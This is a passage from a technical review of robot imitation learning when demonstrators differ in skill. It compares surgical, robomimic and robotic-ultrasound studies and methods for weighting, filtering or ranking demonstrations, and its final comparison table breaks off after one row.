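It is also unclear which kind of expertise helped. The medical students had more surgical training and were apparently more comfortable with the simulator. Engineering students might have done as well after another month of practice with the controller, without learning any surgery. None of the experts was a surgeon, so the study cannot show whether a surgeon with twenty years of experience would teach better than a trained student.

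Keeping only successful demonstrations probably hid part of the difference in skill. In the mug experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, experts succeeded in 90% of attempts and novices with the same view in 53%. Long and colleagues do not report how many attempts their students needed. A hospital that recorded every attempt would also collect the failures, so its non-expert data would be worse than the data in this comparison.

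The simulated exercise has no bleeding or living tissue, and success only requires the needle to end up within 0.5 cm of a point. The task can transfer to hardware, however. Huang and colleagues moved a needle-picking policy from the earlier simulator to a real da Vinci research robot, where it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. They did not compare groups of demonstrators in those trials.

A second surgical comparison also found an advantage for experienced demonstrators. In *Suturing Tasks Automation Based on Skills Learned From Demonstrations*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2024) recorded ten people suturing in a different simulator, four of whom had experience of surgical training and the da Vinci research robot. The program learned a needle path from one stitch and adapted it to other positions without trial and error. On a scale where 1 is a complete stitch and partial failures earn 0.8 or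 0.4, paths from the experienced users averaged 0.915 and those from the others 0.742. This study also doesn't separate surgical experience from practice on the equipment, but it makes it less likely that the experts' advantage is limited to needle picking or to one learning method.

### One operator and 160 demonstrations

More recent surgical work doesn't always report more about the demonstrator's skill. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, a robot assists with suturing by finding the trailing thread, grasping it and pulling it taut. To keep the style of movement consistent, one operator gave all 160 demonstrations, moving a second arm that the robot copied while a colleague handled the needle and thread. The paper doesn't report the operator's surgical training or experience with the arm.

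The study had one demonstrator, of unknown skill, so it cannot show how skill affects what a robot learns. It does show that policies trained on the same recordings can perform differently. Four types of policy succeeded in 50% to 75% of their 20 trials each. The most successful, a version of π0, moved smoothly and took 6.6 seconds on average, while a diffusion policy kept stopping to adjust and took 27.8 seconds. The demonstrator alone cannot explain that hesitation, since both policies had the same one.

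The team also tried the π0 policy with a surgeon stitching an artificial wound, and the robot handled the thread correctly for 23 of 25 stitches. The surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as people do for a human assistant, so this result partly reflects the surgeon's skill.

The team suggests that recording several operators would be a useful next step. But better demonstrators might not fix the depth errors described earlier. These errors rose to 40–65% of trials when the team removed the side camera, even though the demonstrations came from the same person.

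## Six operators of unequal skill, and methods that weight or discard demonstrations

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how mixing operators of unequal skill affects a robot on ordinary handling tasks that involved no patients. Their datasets, known as robomimic, have become a common benchmark for methods that give weaker demonstrations less weight or discard them.

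### Three hundred demonstrations against two hundred

Six people steered a simulated robot arm with a smartphone while watching it in a web browser, some from thousands of miles away. On most tasks each person gave 50 demonstrations, making 300 per task. The researchers classed two people as experienced ("better"), two as adequate ("okay") and two as inexperienced ("worse"). For comparison, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations. In the Can task, the arm moves a drinks can from one bin to another. In the Square task, it fits a square nut onto a rod, which takes more precision.

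The team trained several kinds of policy, including plain behaviour cloning, which chooses each action from the current observation alone, and a version that adds a memory of recent observations. The table gives their success rates, averaged over three training runs.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Can: plain / with memory | Square: plain / with memory | Mean steps per Square demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
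| One experienced operator | 200 | 95% / 100% | 79% / 84% | 151 (±20) |
| All six | 300 | 86% / 100% | 53% / 78% | 269 (±123) |
| Better pair | 100 | 83% / 99% | 59% / 66% | 185 (±46) |
| Okay pair | 100 | 72% / 95% | 27% / 45% | 265 (±78) |
| Worse pair | 100 | 57% / 92% | 22% / 39% | 357 (±150) |
| Worse and better pairs | 200 | 76% / 100% | 47% / 73% | 271 (±140) |

With plain cloning, the larger dataset gave clearly worse results on Square, even though its policies had 500 steps to finish the task and the others had 400. Adding memory to the policy closed most of the gap on Square, but not on every task. On Transport, a two-armed task, a policy with memory and camera images succeeded 72% of the time when trained on 300 demonstrations from two proficient operators working together, and 42% of the time when trained on 300 from pairs drawn from the six.

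It is hard to tell what caused the worse results, because going from the single operator to the six adds people, lowers the average skill and makes the recordings less alike all at once. Even the better pair were slower than the single operator, so no subset of the six isolates the effect of adding people. Comparing the pairs doesn't separate skill from consistency, because the slower ones also varied more. A cleaner test would compare one operator with six equally quick ones who together gave the same total number of demonstrations. Skill here also includes the ability to steer an arm with a phone, as it included familiarity with the simulator in the needle experiment.

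In one small dataset, a single experienced operator demonstrated twice from each of 100 starting positions, once putting the can in the bin and once throwing it aside. The policy with memory succeeded in 70% of its attempts after training on all 200 recordings, although 100 good recordings are enough for it to succeed almost every time. One skilled person can therefore produce data as confusing as a mixed group's if that person pursues different goals in situations that look the same.

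The last row of the table complicates the case for discarding weak demonstrations. Adding the worse pair's 100 recordings to the better pair's lowered plain cloning on Square from 59% to 47%, but raised the policy with memory from 66% to 73%. Perhaps memory of recent moments lets the network identify which operator's style it is following, so the extra data cover more situations without making its actions less precise.

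### Estimating how skilled each demonstrator is

If a program knew who the weaker demonstrators were, it could keep their recordings and trust them less. Tangkaratt and colleagues do this in VILD by giving each demonstrator a noise level. They assume that everyone has the same best action $a$ in mind, and that demonstrator $k$ actually performs

$$u_k = a + e_k, \qquad e_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C_k)$$

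where $C_k$ is small for an expert and large for an amateur. For a single quantity such as force, $C_k$ is just a variance $\sigma_k^2$. If the variances were known, the best estimate of the right action would be

$$\hat a = \frac{\sum_k u_k/\sigma_k^2}{\sum_k 1/\sigma_k^2}$$

In the earlier example, the two sonographers' forces scatter by 1 N and 5 N. Averaging them equally gave a variance of 6.5, far worse than the variance of 1 from the better sonographer alone. This formula gives them weights of 96% and 4%, which lowers the variance to 0.96, so including the clumsier sonographer now helps very slightly.

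The variances aren't known in advance, so VILD estimates them together with a reward function and trains the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward. A penalty keeps the program from attributing every disagreement to a demonstrator's extreme noise. In tests with ten simulated demonstrators, VILD scored 4,559 points on a running task, compared with 1,244 for the best rival method. It ranked the demonstrators correctly, but its noise estimates for the worst ones were inaccurate. The demonstrators were a trained program with artificial noise added, which is close to what the method assumes. VILD also relies on reinforcement learning, which is impractical on patients.

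A single noise level also can't describe a sonographer who keeps good contact but gets lost behind the ribs. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, let skill depend on the situation. Their method, ILEED, gives demonstrator $i$ in situation $s$ an expertise between 0 and 1:

$$\rho(s, i) = \sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

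Here $f(s)$ is a list of numbers giving how much each of several skills matters in the situation, and $\omega_i$ lists how good the demonstrator is at each. The program multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the two skills are keeping contact and working around ribs, and a sonographer has $\omega = (1.5, -0.5)$. Where only contact matters, $f = (2, 0)$, the total is 3 and the expertise is 0.95. Where only working around ribs matters, $f = (0, 2)$, the total is −1 and the expertise is 0.27. In practice, the program finds the skills itself and nobody names them.

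Expertise then sets how closely the demonstrator follows the best policy $\pi^*$. With a menu of $|A|$ possible movements,

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho(s,i)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho(s,i)}{|A|}$$

so an expertise of 1 means following the best policy and 0 means choosing at random. For continuous movements, lower expertise widens the scatter around the best one. The program adjusts the policy, $f$ and $\omega$ together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If it sets every expertise to 1, the result is ordinary behaviour cloning.

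The data don't always determine the best policy. Suppose the best policy tilts the probe left 80% of the time and right 20%, and two sonographers have expertise values of 1 and 0.5. They will tilt left in 80% and 65% of their recordings. But a policy that always tilts left, with expertise values of 0.6 and 0.3, gives the same percentages.

Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method can rule out such alternatives under five conditions. Demonstrators must err in the way the model assumes, the program must be able to represent the best policy, and every demonstrator must have some chance of meeting every situation. The program must also know the true $f(s)$. Finally, situations must share enough skills that lowering everyone's estimated expertise in one situation would worsen the fit in others. More demonstrators make this last condition easier to meet. In practice, the program must learn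 $f(s)$ from the same recordings, so the guarantee doesn't cover normal use.

On robomimic's Square task, Beliaev and colleagues used a simpler version of their method, with one fixed skill value per operator. It averaged 66.4% over seven subsets of the data, compared with 61.6% for cloning with memory. But with all six operators, whose skills differ most, both methods reached 78%. The biggest gains, of 7 to 8 points, came from pairs of operators with similar skill, where estimating skill should help less. Some of the benefit may therefore come from something other than telling good operators from bad.

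They tested situation-dependent skill only in simulated grid worlds, with three artificial demonstrators, each expert in one of three rooms. When the demonstrators acted sensibly only 1% of the time in the other two rooms, ILEED scored 0.70 and the best demonstrator 0.44. When all three were expert everywhere, ILEED scored slightly below them, 0.89 against 0.94.

Both methods treat poor skill as scatter around the right action. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allow for consistent mistakes. They assume that each demonstrator switches between a good policy and a poor one, and that everyone shares the same two. Only the proportion $\alpha_i$ of good behaviour differs:

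$$p_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\, p_{\text{good}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\, p_{\text{poor}}(s,a)$$

The program first learns to predict who made each recorded move. These predictions help identify good moves because good demonstrators make a disproportionate share of them. For example, if two people contribute equal numbers of moves, and 90% of the first person's moves are good but only 10% of the second's, then nine in ten good moves come from the first. The program converts its predictions into a score for each move, counts how many of each person's moves score above one half, uses those counts to improve the scoring, and repeats. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, with the score as the reward.

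The method needs demonstrators who differ in their proportions of good and poor moves, and data that include some moves that are certainly good and some that are certainly poor. Even then, the recordings fit equally well with the labels "good" and "poor" swapped, so an expert has to check a few moves. The team used five checks and found that a single check worked about as well.

On a simulated four-legged robot, the method scored 6,085 points, compared with 1,428 for ILEED. It still scored 5,932 when 90% of the data came from the poor policy. But the six demonstrators were mixtures of two saved versions of one program, so the assumptions about shared behaviour were guaranteed to hold. The researchers also gave the method the true share of good data, which a hospital wouldn't know. When they set that share to 20% instead of the true 10%, the score fell from 5,932 to 1,757.

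### Ranking recordings and discarding the worst

Filtering is simpler. A program scores each recording, the team drops the lowest-scoring ones, and any kind of policy can learn from the rest.

One score comes from information theory. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, estimate how much each recording contributes to the mutual information between situations $S$ and actions $A$:

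$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

The entropy $H(A)$ is high when the actions are varied, and $H(A \mid S)$ is low when the situation makes them predictable. A good recording on this measure contains many different movements, each predictable from what the robot sensed. The method, DemInf, compresses the observations and actions into short codes, compares each moment with its nearest neighbours in the data, and averages the result over the recording. Training on the filtered data improved results on robomimic by 5–10%.

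DemInf assumes that every demonstration succeeded. It also gives lower scores to demonstrations that use information the robot lacks, which Hejna and colleagues consider an advantage. The careful sonographer from the earlier example would therefore score lower for pressing lightly after a patient mentions tenderness.

A second approach asks what each recording does to the finished robot. If $J(D)$ is the performance of a policy trained on dataset $D$, the influence of recording $\tau$ is

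$$J(D) - J(D \setminus \tau)$$

where $D \setminus \tau$ is the same dataset without it. Retraining once per recording would take far too long, so a method called CUPID approximates the difference. Sojib and colleagues point out that it still has to run the learned policy many times, which can be risky on a real robot when the training data are of mixed quality.

They propose a much cheaper score based on smoothness. It splits the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast oscillations and adds up their power, on the theory that beginners make more jerky corrections. Scoring robomimic took about 10 seconds per task, compared with roughly five hours for DemInf and six for CUPID. The team then removed half of the demonstrations by each method and trained diffusion policies on the rest. They also used a second dataset, Layman2, from 15 non-experts. These are the success rates for policies that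 received exact object positions instead of camera images:

| Data | Nothing removed | Removed by skill label | DemInf | CUPID | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic, Can | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Robomimic, Square | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Layman2, Can | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Layman2, Square | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

Filtering helped most where the data were worst. With camera images, filtering barely changed the robomimic results, which went from 0.97 to 0.99 on Can and from 0.87 to 0.85 on Square. When five older adults taught a real robot to open a microwave, removing 40% of their demonstrations based on the smoothness score raised average success from 15% to 38%, though the benefit varied a lot from person to person.

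These are useful results, but the score may not measure smoothness. Sojib and colleagues add up the power at all frequencies, and by a standard identity (Parseval's theorem) that total is

$$\sum_k |X_k|^2 = T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the hand's position at moment $t$ and $T$ the number of moments. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the order of the positions. A smooth sweep and the same positions shuffled into a violent zigzag would score the same. What raises the score is a longer recording, or one made further from the origin of the coordinates. If the team's code follows the printed formula, the method is probably discarding slow demonstrations. That would still work on robomimic, where the worse pair took about twice as long as the better pair. The researchers compared their score with path length and jerk, but report no comparison with duration.

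*Learning from the Best* (Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui, 2026) uses two measures that do depend on the shape of a movement. Spectral arc length, which comes from rehabilitation medicine, is the length of a curve that plots the strength of each frequency in the hand's speed on a logarithmic scale. The curve is short when the fast oscillations die away quickly. Trajectory-envelope distance measures how far the path departs from a simple curve fitted to it.

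On Transport, a policy trained on the 50 smoothest of 300 demonstrations by arc length succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 46% for the 50 chosen by the envelope measure and 39% for all 300. On Square, the two selections of 50 gave 72% and 75%, slightly below the 76% from the full set, so discarding five sixths of the data made training faster but did not improve success. Another comparison used only the better pair's 100 demonstrations of Square. The 50 that departed least from their fitted curves gave 82%, and the other 50 gave 47%. Both operators were experienced, so a skill label would not have separated the two halves.

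### The sonographer who goes back for another look

None of these studies tested its method on sonographers. An invented examination can at least show which way each score would lean.

A novice and a skilled sonographer each scan a patient's liver, sweeping the probe to the right and then, at a different tilt, back to the left. The novice makes two steady sweeps in 15 seconds, ends on an acceptable standard plane and misses a small lesion. The skilled sonographer sees the lesion as a faint dark spot, goes back and forth over it while changing tilt and pressure, saves an image of it and ends on the same plane after 45 seconds. Both recordings count as successes if success is defined as reaching the standard plane.

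| Method | Likely to rate higher | What could reverse this |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral power (Sojib and colleagues) | Novice | Nothing in the image |
| Arc length and envelope distance (Kulkarni and colleagues) | Novice | Nothing in the image |
| DemInf | Novice, if its code for the image loses the lesion | A code that keeps the lesion |
| CUPID | Depends on the test of success | Counting lesions found |
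| VILD and ILEED | Novice, if most demonstrators sweep straight past | Enough other demonstrators who search |
| Pan, Lu and colleagues | Unclear | An expert's check of the right moment |

On spectral power, a recording three times as long scores nine times worse if both probes stay equally far from the origin on average. The other two smoothness measures would penalise the reversals themselves, though they should penalise a slow, deliberate search less than a tremor. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid penalising some necessary abrupt movements by splitting the path wherever the gripper grasps or releases something. This wouldn't help with ultrasound, because the probe stays on the skin throughout.

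DemInf could score either the novice or the sonographer higher. A single move adds roughly $\log_2\big(p(a \mid s)/p(a)\big)$ to the mutual information. Suppose half of all recorded moves go right and half go left, and the tilt of the probe predicts the direction 90% of the time. A move with the sweep then adds $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$, and a move against it adds $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$. The novice, who always moves with the sweep, averages 0.85 per move. The sonographer, who moves against the sweep half the time while searching, averages −0.74.

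Now suppose the compressed image keeps the lesion, and 90% of the moves made with the lesion in view go towards it. The sonographer moves towards it every time and scores 0.85. The novice passes over it, moving towards it half the time and away from it the other half, and scores −0.74. Their ranking has reversed, although neither moved differently. Compression tends to lose details such as a small grey spot.

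VILD and ILEED have a related weakness. If most of the recordings show the probe sweeping straight on, the program treats that as the best action and going back as random error by an unskilled operator. ILEED's situation-dependent version could in principle learn that this sonographer is the expert when a lesion is in view, but it would need recordings of other people who search in the same way. The method of Pan, Lu and colleagues consults an expert, but only about single moves. Five moves taken at random from the two scans would probably miss the moment when the sonographer goes back.

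### When most demonstrators share a fault

Weighting can also make a shared bias worse. Suppose five of six sonographers hold the probe 5 degrees off the correct angle, the sixth holds it correctly, and each varies by 1 degree from scan to scan. A plain average is $25/6 = 4.2$ degrees off. A method like VILD estimates noise from disagreement, so its estimate of the correct angle settles near that of the five. Measured from there, the average squared deviation is about 1 for each of the five and about 26 for the sixth. The only correct sonographer therefore gets the lowest weight, about 0.04 compared with 1 for each of the others, and the weighted average is $25/5.04 \approx 5.0$ degrees off.

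Smoothness scores don't depend on what most operators do, but they miss a steady 5-degree error because the motion is still smooth. Pan, Lu and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their method coped when 90% of the data came from the same poor policy, because the demonstrators followed that policy at different rates, from 85% to 95% of the time. If all six sonographers always made the same mistake, the recordings would contain no difference to learn from.

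### Rare manoeuvres

Filtering can also remove rare but essential techniques. Suppose that in 6 of 300 liver scans, the sonographer could see the liver only by tilting the probe steeply under the ribs while the patient held a breath. Keeping 50 scans at random would retain one of the six on average, with about a one-in-three chance of losing them all. Filtering by a score that penalizes long recordings or abrupt movements would probably remove all six.

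The usual tests would barely detect this loss, because the manoeuvre matters for 2% of patients and a trial of 50 attempts would include about one of them. A robot could improve from 91% to 100% on a benchmark, as on the Can task, and still have lost its only way of scanning those patients. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that less contradictory data help only if the remaining recordings still cover the situations that the task requires.

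Evidence from general robotics suggests being careful about which recordings to drop. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which robots coped better with new settings after training on more environments and objects, while further demonstrations in the same environment helped less and less. By analogy, a team would lose little by discarding the tenth scan of one volunteer, but could lose a lot by discarding the only scan of a patient with unusual anatomy. The team could rank each scan only against scans of similar patients, or keep every recording in which a clinician marked a finding. The second rule would keep the searching sonographer's scan, but someone would have to check the images as well as the movement.

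## Learning what the sonographer was looking for instead of how the probe moved

Filtering changes which recordings a robot learns from, but it still copies the movements in those that remain. A robot can instead learn which images the sonographer was trying to get, then find its own probe movements to reach them. Someone has to judge which image is best, and that judgement may vary between sonographers too.

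### Why a skilled scan is a poor path to copy

Much of an ultrasound recording shows the sonographer searching for the right view. The 2016 study *SonoNet* describes 2,638 videos of whole fetal examinations, which average more than 13 minutes and 20,000 frames each. It sorts the views that sonographers needed into only 13 kinds.

Dromey, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensionless squared jerk*, tracked the probe while ten experienced and ten novice operators looked for three standard views of a phantom fetus. The experienced operators moved it 52 cm on average and took about three minutes, compared with 2.2 m and 11 minutes for the novices. Even the experienced operators' half a metre for three views leaves room for overshooting and going back.

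A sonographer's detours depend on what they didn't yet know about a particular patient's body. If they slide the probe too far, see the kidney disappear and return, copying the overshoot won't help a robot scan the next patient, whose kidney is in a different place. Bi and colleagues, whose robot learns from probe paths, write that imitation learning should ultimately also reproduce the cues and spatial reasoning behind sonographers' decisions.

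### Ranking images by when they appeared

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, and the robot then looks for movements that score well on it. The common "maximum entropy" version assumes that demonstrators are more likely to take paths with higher total reward. Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning rewards from exploratory demonstrations using probabilistic temporal ranking* that, in practice, this version tends to assign high reward to whatever appears often. If a sonographer spends 40 seconds among shadows and two seconds on a tumour, the shadows can end up with the higher reward.

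Burke and colleagues assume instead that people generally improve their view as they search, so later images tend to be better. Their program draws pairs of images from the same recording and fits a score $r$ to each image so that

$$P(\text{image } j \text{ came later than image } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_j - r_i)}}$$

A set of kidney scans might contain three kinds of image. A is mostly black, B shows part of the kidney and C shows all of it. Suppose B comes later than A in 75% of the pairs that contain both, C comes later than B in 75%, and C comes later than A in 90%. The formula turns each percentage into a difference in score, equal to the logarithm of the odds. Odds of 3 to 1 give $\ln 3 = 1.1$, and odds of 9 to 1 give $\ln 9 = 2.2$. If A scores 0, then B scores 1.1 and C scores 2.2, which fits all three percentages exactly. Only the differences matter, so scores of 5, 6.1 and 7.2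 would fit equally well. The scores rank C above B and B above A even though the sonographers sometimes lost the kidney after finding it. The ranking would be the same if B filled most of every recording.

To test this, the team hid a lump of Blu Tack in a soft container of ultrasound gel, and a demonstrator guided a robot arm to it ten times. The robot then searched for the lump by itself, trying positions that were likely to score high or provide new information. It made 15 attempts with the ranking reward and 15 with a maximum entropy reward. With the ranking reward, it found the lump consistently, and its final images averaged 0.254 on a scale built from human comparisons, against 0.119 with the maximum entropy reward.

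Both versions used the same search program and the same compressed images, so the difference comes from how they inferred the reward. Part of it may be the amount of training data. Burke and colleagues point out that ranking could learn from 50,000 pairs of images, while the maximum entropy method treated each of the ten recordings as a single example. In a simulated grid, the two methods did equally well when the demonstrations went straight to the goal, and ranking did better only when the demonstrations included searching.

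### When later is not better

Temporal ranking fails if the demonstrations never reach the goal, and it makes little sense for tasks that don't progress toward one. Burke and colleagues tried it on a simulated hopping robot, where every moment of good hopping is worth about the same. The robot scored 183 points, compared with 3,437 for its demonstrator.

An examination with several targets would cause similar trouble. If a sonographer always saves the kidney image first and the liver image second, good liver images will rank above equally good kidney images. A team would have to split the recording by target.

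Even with one target, the last image may not be the best. In *Measuring proximity to standard planes during fetal brain ultrasound scanning*, Di Vece, Cirigliano and colleagues (2024) used a network to estimate how far each frame in scans by 17 sonographers was from a standard plane through the fetal brain. The sonographers froze the image near the closest point but not exactly at it, though some of the gap may be error in the network's estimates.

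The learned score is also unreliable for images unlike any in the recordings. *Rank2Reward* (2024), a study of rewards learned from video, reports this problem and deals with it by keeping the robot close to situations the experts visited. In ultrasound, that would make the robot depend somewhat on the demonstrators' routes again.

### How the Intelligent Robotic Sonographer works

Zhongliang Jiang's group in Munich, which is separate from the UltraBot group, built on temporal ranking in *Intelligent Robotic Sonographer* (Jiang, Bi and colleagues, 2023) but ranked images by the probe's pose instead of by time. They assume that an image is better the closer the probe was to its final pose in that recording. If the sonographer passes over the right spot early and returns to it later, temporal ranking gives the early image a low rank, but this spatial ranking does not.

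The distance between frame $i$ and the end of its recording is

$$D_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{6} k_j \left(\frac{|P_{i,j} - P_{e,j}|}{d_j^{\max}}\right)^2}$$

where $P_i$ is the probe's pose at that frame, $P_e$ is its final pose and $j$ runs over three directions of movement and three of rotation. Dividing by $d_j^{\max}$, the largest such difference in any recording, puts millimetres and degrees on a common scale. The weights $k_j$ give movement and rotation half the total each.

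Because every frame now has a distance, the program can compare frames from different recordings. Five recordings of 100 frames each give 124,750 pairs, compared with 24,750 if both frames had to come from the same recording. Measuring from the end of each recording also suits targets that a sonographer can view correctly from many points, such as a blood vessel seen lengthwise.

A network then learns to score single images from these ranked pairs. The difficulty is that a new patient or a different brightness setting changes the picture even when the anatomy is equivalent. The team therefore uses two encoders, which are networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers. One list should describe the anatomy and the other the appearance, such as brightness and background texture. Three requirements shape them during training:

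- The two lists together must contain enough information to rebuild the image.
- The anatomy list alone must predict which of two images ranks higher.
- The mutual information between the lists, meaning how much one reveals about the other, must be as low as possible.

An operator starts a scan by marking three points around the target, and the robot sweeps the probe over the area once. Software assembles the sweep into a three-dimensional volume and cuts virtual images from it in steps of 3 mm and 5 degrees. In one example, this produced 4,643 images in about four minutes. The network scores all the images, and the robot moves to the pose with the highest smoothed score.

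Real images differ from virtual ones, so the robot then makes a fine search within 10 mm and 10 degrees of that pose and keeps the best real image. A complete search, with five steps in each of two directions of movement and two of rotation, would cover 625 poses. A phantom can lie still for that long, but a patient breathes and moves. The coarse stage needs only one sweep of the patient to produce thousands of virtual images.

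### Tests on phantoms and on recorded necks

The team tested the scoring network on recordings and the complete system on phantoms. The "final-image score" below is the network's score, from 0 to 1, for the image where the expert stopped.

| Test | Did the robot navigate by itself? | Result with appearance separated | Without separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of new vessel, heart and kidney phantoms | No | Final-image scores 1.0, 0.98 and 0.78 | 0.01, 0.70 and 0.21 |
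| Carotid recordings from three new volunteers | No | Final-image scores 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.82, 0.65 and 0.67 |
| Vessel phantom, 40 trials | Yes | Errors of 0.9 mm and 3.0° | Not tested in these trials |
| Chicken heart in wax, 40 trials | Yes | Errors of 2.4 mm and 4.4° | Not tested in these trials |
| Lamb kidney in wax, 40 trials | Yes | Errors of 1.7 mm and 4.0° | Not tested in these trials |

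The largest errors in the robot trials were 7.2 mm and 9.7 degrees. The phantoms differed from those used in training, and the team turned each to four angles, so the robot could not have succeeded by repeating a memorised path.

Separating appearance from anatomy clearly helped with unfamiliar phantoms. In another robot test, on a second vessel and with the machine's brightness turned down, the final error was 3.8 degrees with separation and 19 degrees without it. The carotid results are much more limited. The network learned from two recordings of each of three healthy volunteers and scored one recording from each of three others, but no robot used those scores to find an artery in a person's neck.

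The high carotid scores also don't show that the images were good. The training treats the place where the expert stopped as the best place, so a score of 0.99 means that the network recognised the kind of image this expert stops on. For the heart and kidney, the "correct" pose was the average of the expert's final poses in ten demonstrations, so the 1.7 mm error on the kidney measures the distance from the expert's usual choice.

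The vessel phantom allowed a more independent check because the team could measure the position of the vessel's centreline. In one set of ten trials each, the expert's image plane was on average 9.1 mm from the centreline (standard deviation 1.7 mm), and the robot's was 6.6 mm away (standard deviation 0.1 mm). The robot removed nearly all of the scatter but kept most of the offset, as the earlier formula for shared bias would predict. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the expert missed the offset because moving off-centre changes only the vessel's height in a lengthwise view. But a plane 9 mm from the centreline would miss any vessel less than 18 mm wide, so an error in the measuring system that affected both the expert and the robot may account for some of the offset.

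### The choice of a single expert

Jiang and colleagues had one experienced person give all the training demonstrations and perform the trials they compared the robot against. They chose this design because operators scan differently and they wanted a fair comparison. This is reasonable for a first test of a ranking method, because if two experts had disagreed about the right plane, a poor result could have come from their disagreement instead of the method.

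The drawback is that the study can't distinguish a good image from one that this expert likes. The paper's introduction gives "standardized and operator-independent" images as a goal. A robot trained this way could give the same result no matter who runs it, but it would still be using one operator's standard for a good image.

Jiang and colleagues add that the system could learn from several experts if their demonstrations showed no significant variation between operators. They don't define "significant", and a statistical test on a few recordings could easily miss a real difference. Suppose two experts' chosen positions differ by 2 mm on average, each person's choices scatter by 2 mm, and each records five scans. A t-test would detect the difference only about 29% of the time. The condition also excludes the cases where having several experts would be most informative, when they disagree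 and someone has to find out who is right.

The system includes a filter that fits a bell-shaped distribution to the final poses of all the demonstrations and discards any that lie too far out. With ten demonstrations, as in the phantom tests, it probably discards nothing. On the filter's scale, no point in a set of $n$ can have a squared distance from the mean greater than $n - 1$, which is 9 here, while the usual 5% cutoff for six dimensions is 12.6. The filter could work with many more recordings, but like the weighting methods, it would penalize a lone expert who was correct.

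### Do differences in judgement remain?

Ranking removes many differences in movement. If one sonographer approaches the kidney from the left and another from below, and both finish on the same view, that view gets the highest score. Slow and fast scans can also produce the same ranking. The sonographer's route still determines which intermediate images the network learns to score, but the robot doesn't have to follow that route.

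The kind of ranking determines how differences in sonographers' judgement affect what the robot learns. Suppose a lenient sonographer stops at a slightly slanted view and never sees the exact plane, while a strict one passes through the slanted view and continues to the exact plane. Temporal ranking compares images only within a recording, and only the strict sonographer's recordings contain both views, so the exact plane ranks higher and the robot learns the stricter standard. Spatial ranking compares images across recordings and gives both sonographers' final images a distance of zero. The lenient sonographer's slanted view then ties with the exact plane, which makes the distinction between the two views less clear.

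If both sonographers see both views and prefer different ones, neither ranking can show which of them is right. Suppose three out of four recordings pass the exact plane and settle on the slanted one, and the fourth does the reverse. With one pair from each recording, temporal ranking scores the slanted view $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ higher. A robot that looks for the highest score will choose the slanted view every time, as in a majority vote.

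It is also uncertain whether experts prefer the most useful image. Di Vece and colleagues found that closeness to the standard plane did not by itself predict experts' quality ratings, which is a problem for a method that measures quality by closeness. In the phantom study by Dromey and colleagues, the experienced operators' images scored 11.8 out of 15 and the novices' scored 10.2. But both groups measured the thigh bone at about 44 mm, although the manufacturer gave its length as 37 mm, and both overestimated the fetus's weight by more than 20%. How the operators placed the measuring marks may explain part of this. A robot that learned only which images the experienced group preferred could not detect the error.

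### Giving the robot pictures of the target

A team can also make the sonographer's judgement explicit by giving the robot examples of the views it should reach. In *Action-Conditioned World Model for Goal Plane Guidance in Robotic Neck Ultrasound*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a sonographer define a series of target views for the carotid artery and the thyroid, with several images representing each view.

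Their policy first learned by imitation. It then trained with a "world model", a network that predicts the next ultrasound image from recent images and a proposed movement. The reward depended on whether the predicted image was closer to the target, so this stage needed no patient. The world model could learn from any tracked scan, including random sweeps, because it only had to predict the result of a movement, whether or not the movement was a good one.

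In 20 trials per task on a real robot, this practice raised the success rate for reaching the last carotid view from 30% to 70%. For the thyroid scan, which has four targets in sequence, the rate rose from 0% to 65%. The imitation policy had reached the first thyroid target in 80% of trials but the third in only 20%, so practice helped most late in the scan, after small errors had built up.

The target pictures still reflect the demonstrators' standards, though a hospital could inspect and replace those pictures. But the reward measures the distance to the nearest target picture. If one sonographer contributes a few slanted views, a slanted view earns the same reward as an exact one, even if everyone else's examples are exact.

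### Coaching a robot while it practises

Raina, Balakuntala and colleagues (2024), in *Coaching a Robotic Sonographer*, bring in the expert during practice. Their robot learns to scan a bladder phantom by trial and error. A network trained earlier rates each image from 1 to 5, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{q}{5} + 10 \times [q = 5]$$

where $q$ is the rating and the bracket equals 1 for a top-rated image and 0 otherwise. An image rated 4 earns 0.8 and one rated 5 earns 11, so the robot has a strong reason to keep looking for the best view. It also has little guidance until it gets there, and without help it spent much of its practice among poor images.

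At intervals the robot pauses and an expert pushes the arm towards a better position, angle or pressure, until the network rates the image at least 4. The program smoothly adjusts the robot's planned path to include the correction, runs the new path and records what the robot sensed and did. Further training then brings the policy closer to those movements. Like DAgger, this method collects expert guidance in situations that the robot's own actions have led to.

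The team trained one policy without coaching and three with it, then ran each ten times, with up to 50 steps per run. The second phantom had an added layer of gel.

| Coaching | High-quality images per run, first phantom | Second phantom | First good image, first phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.5 | step 45 |
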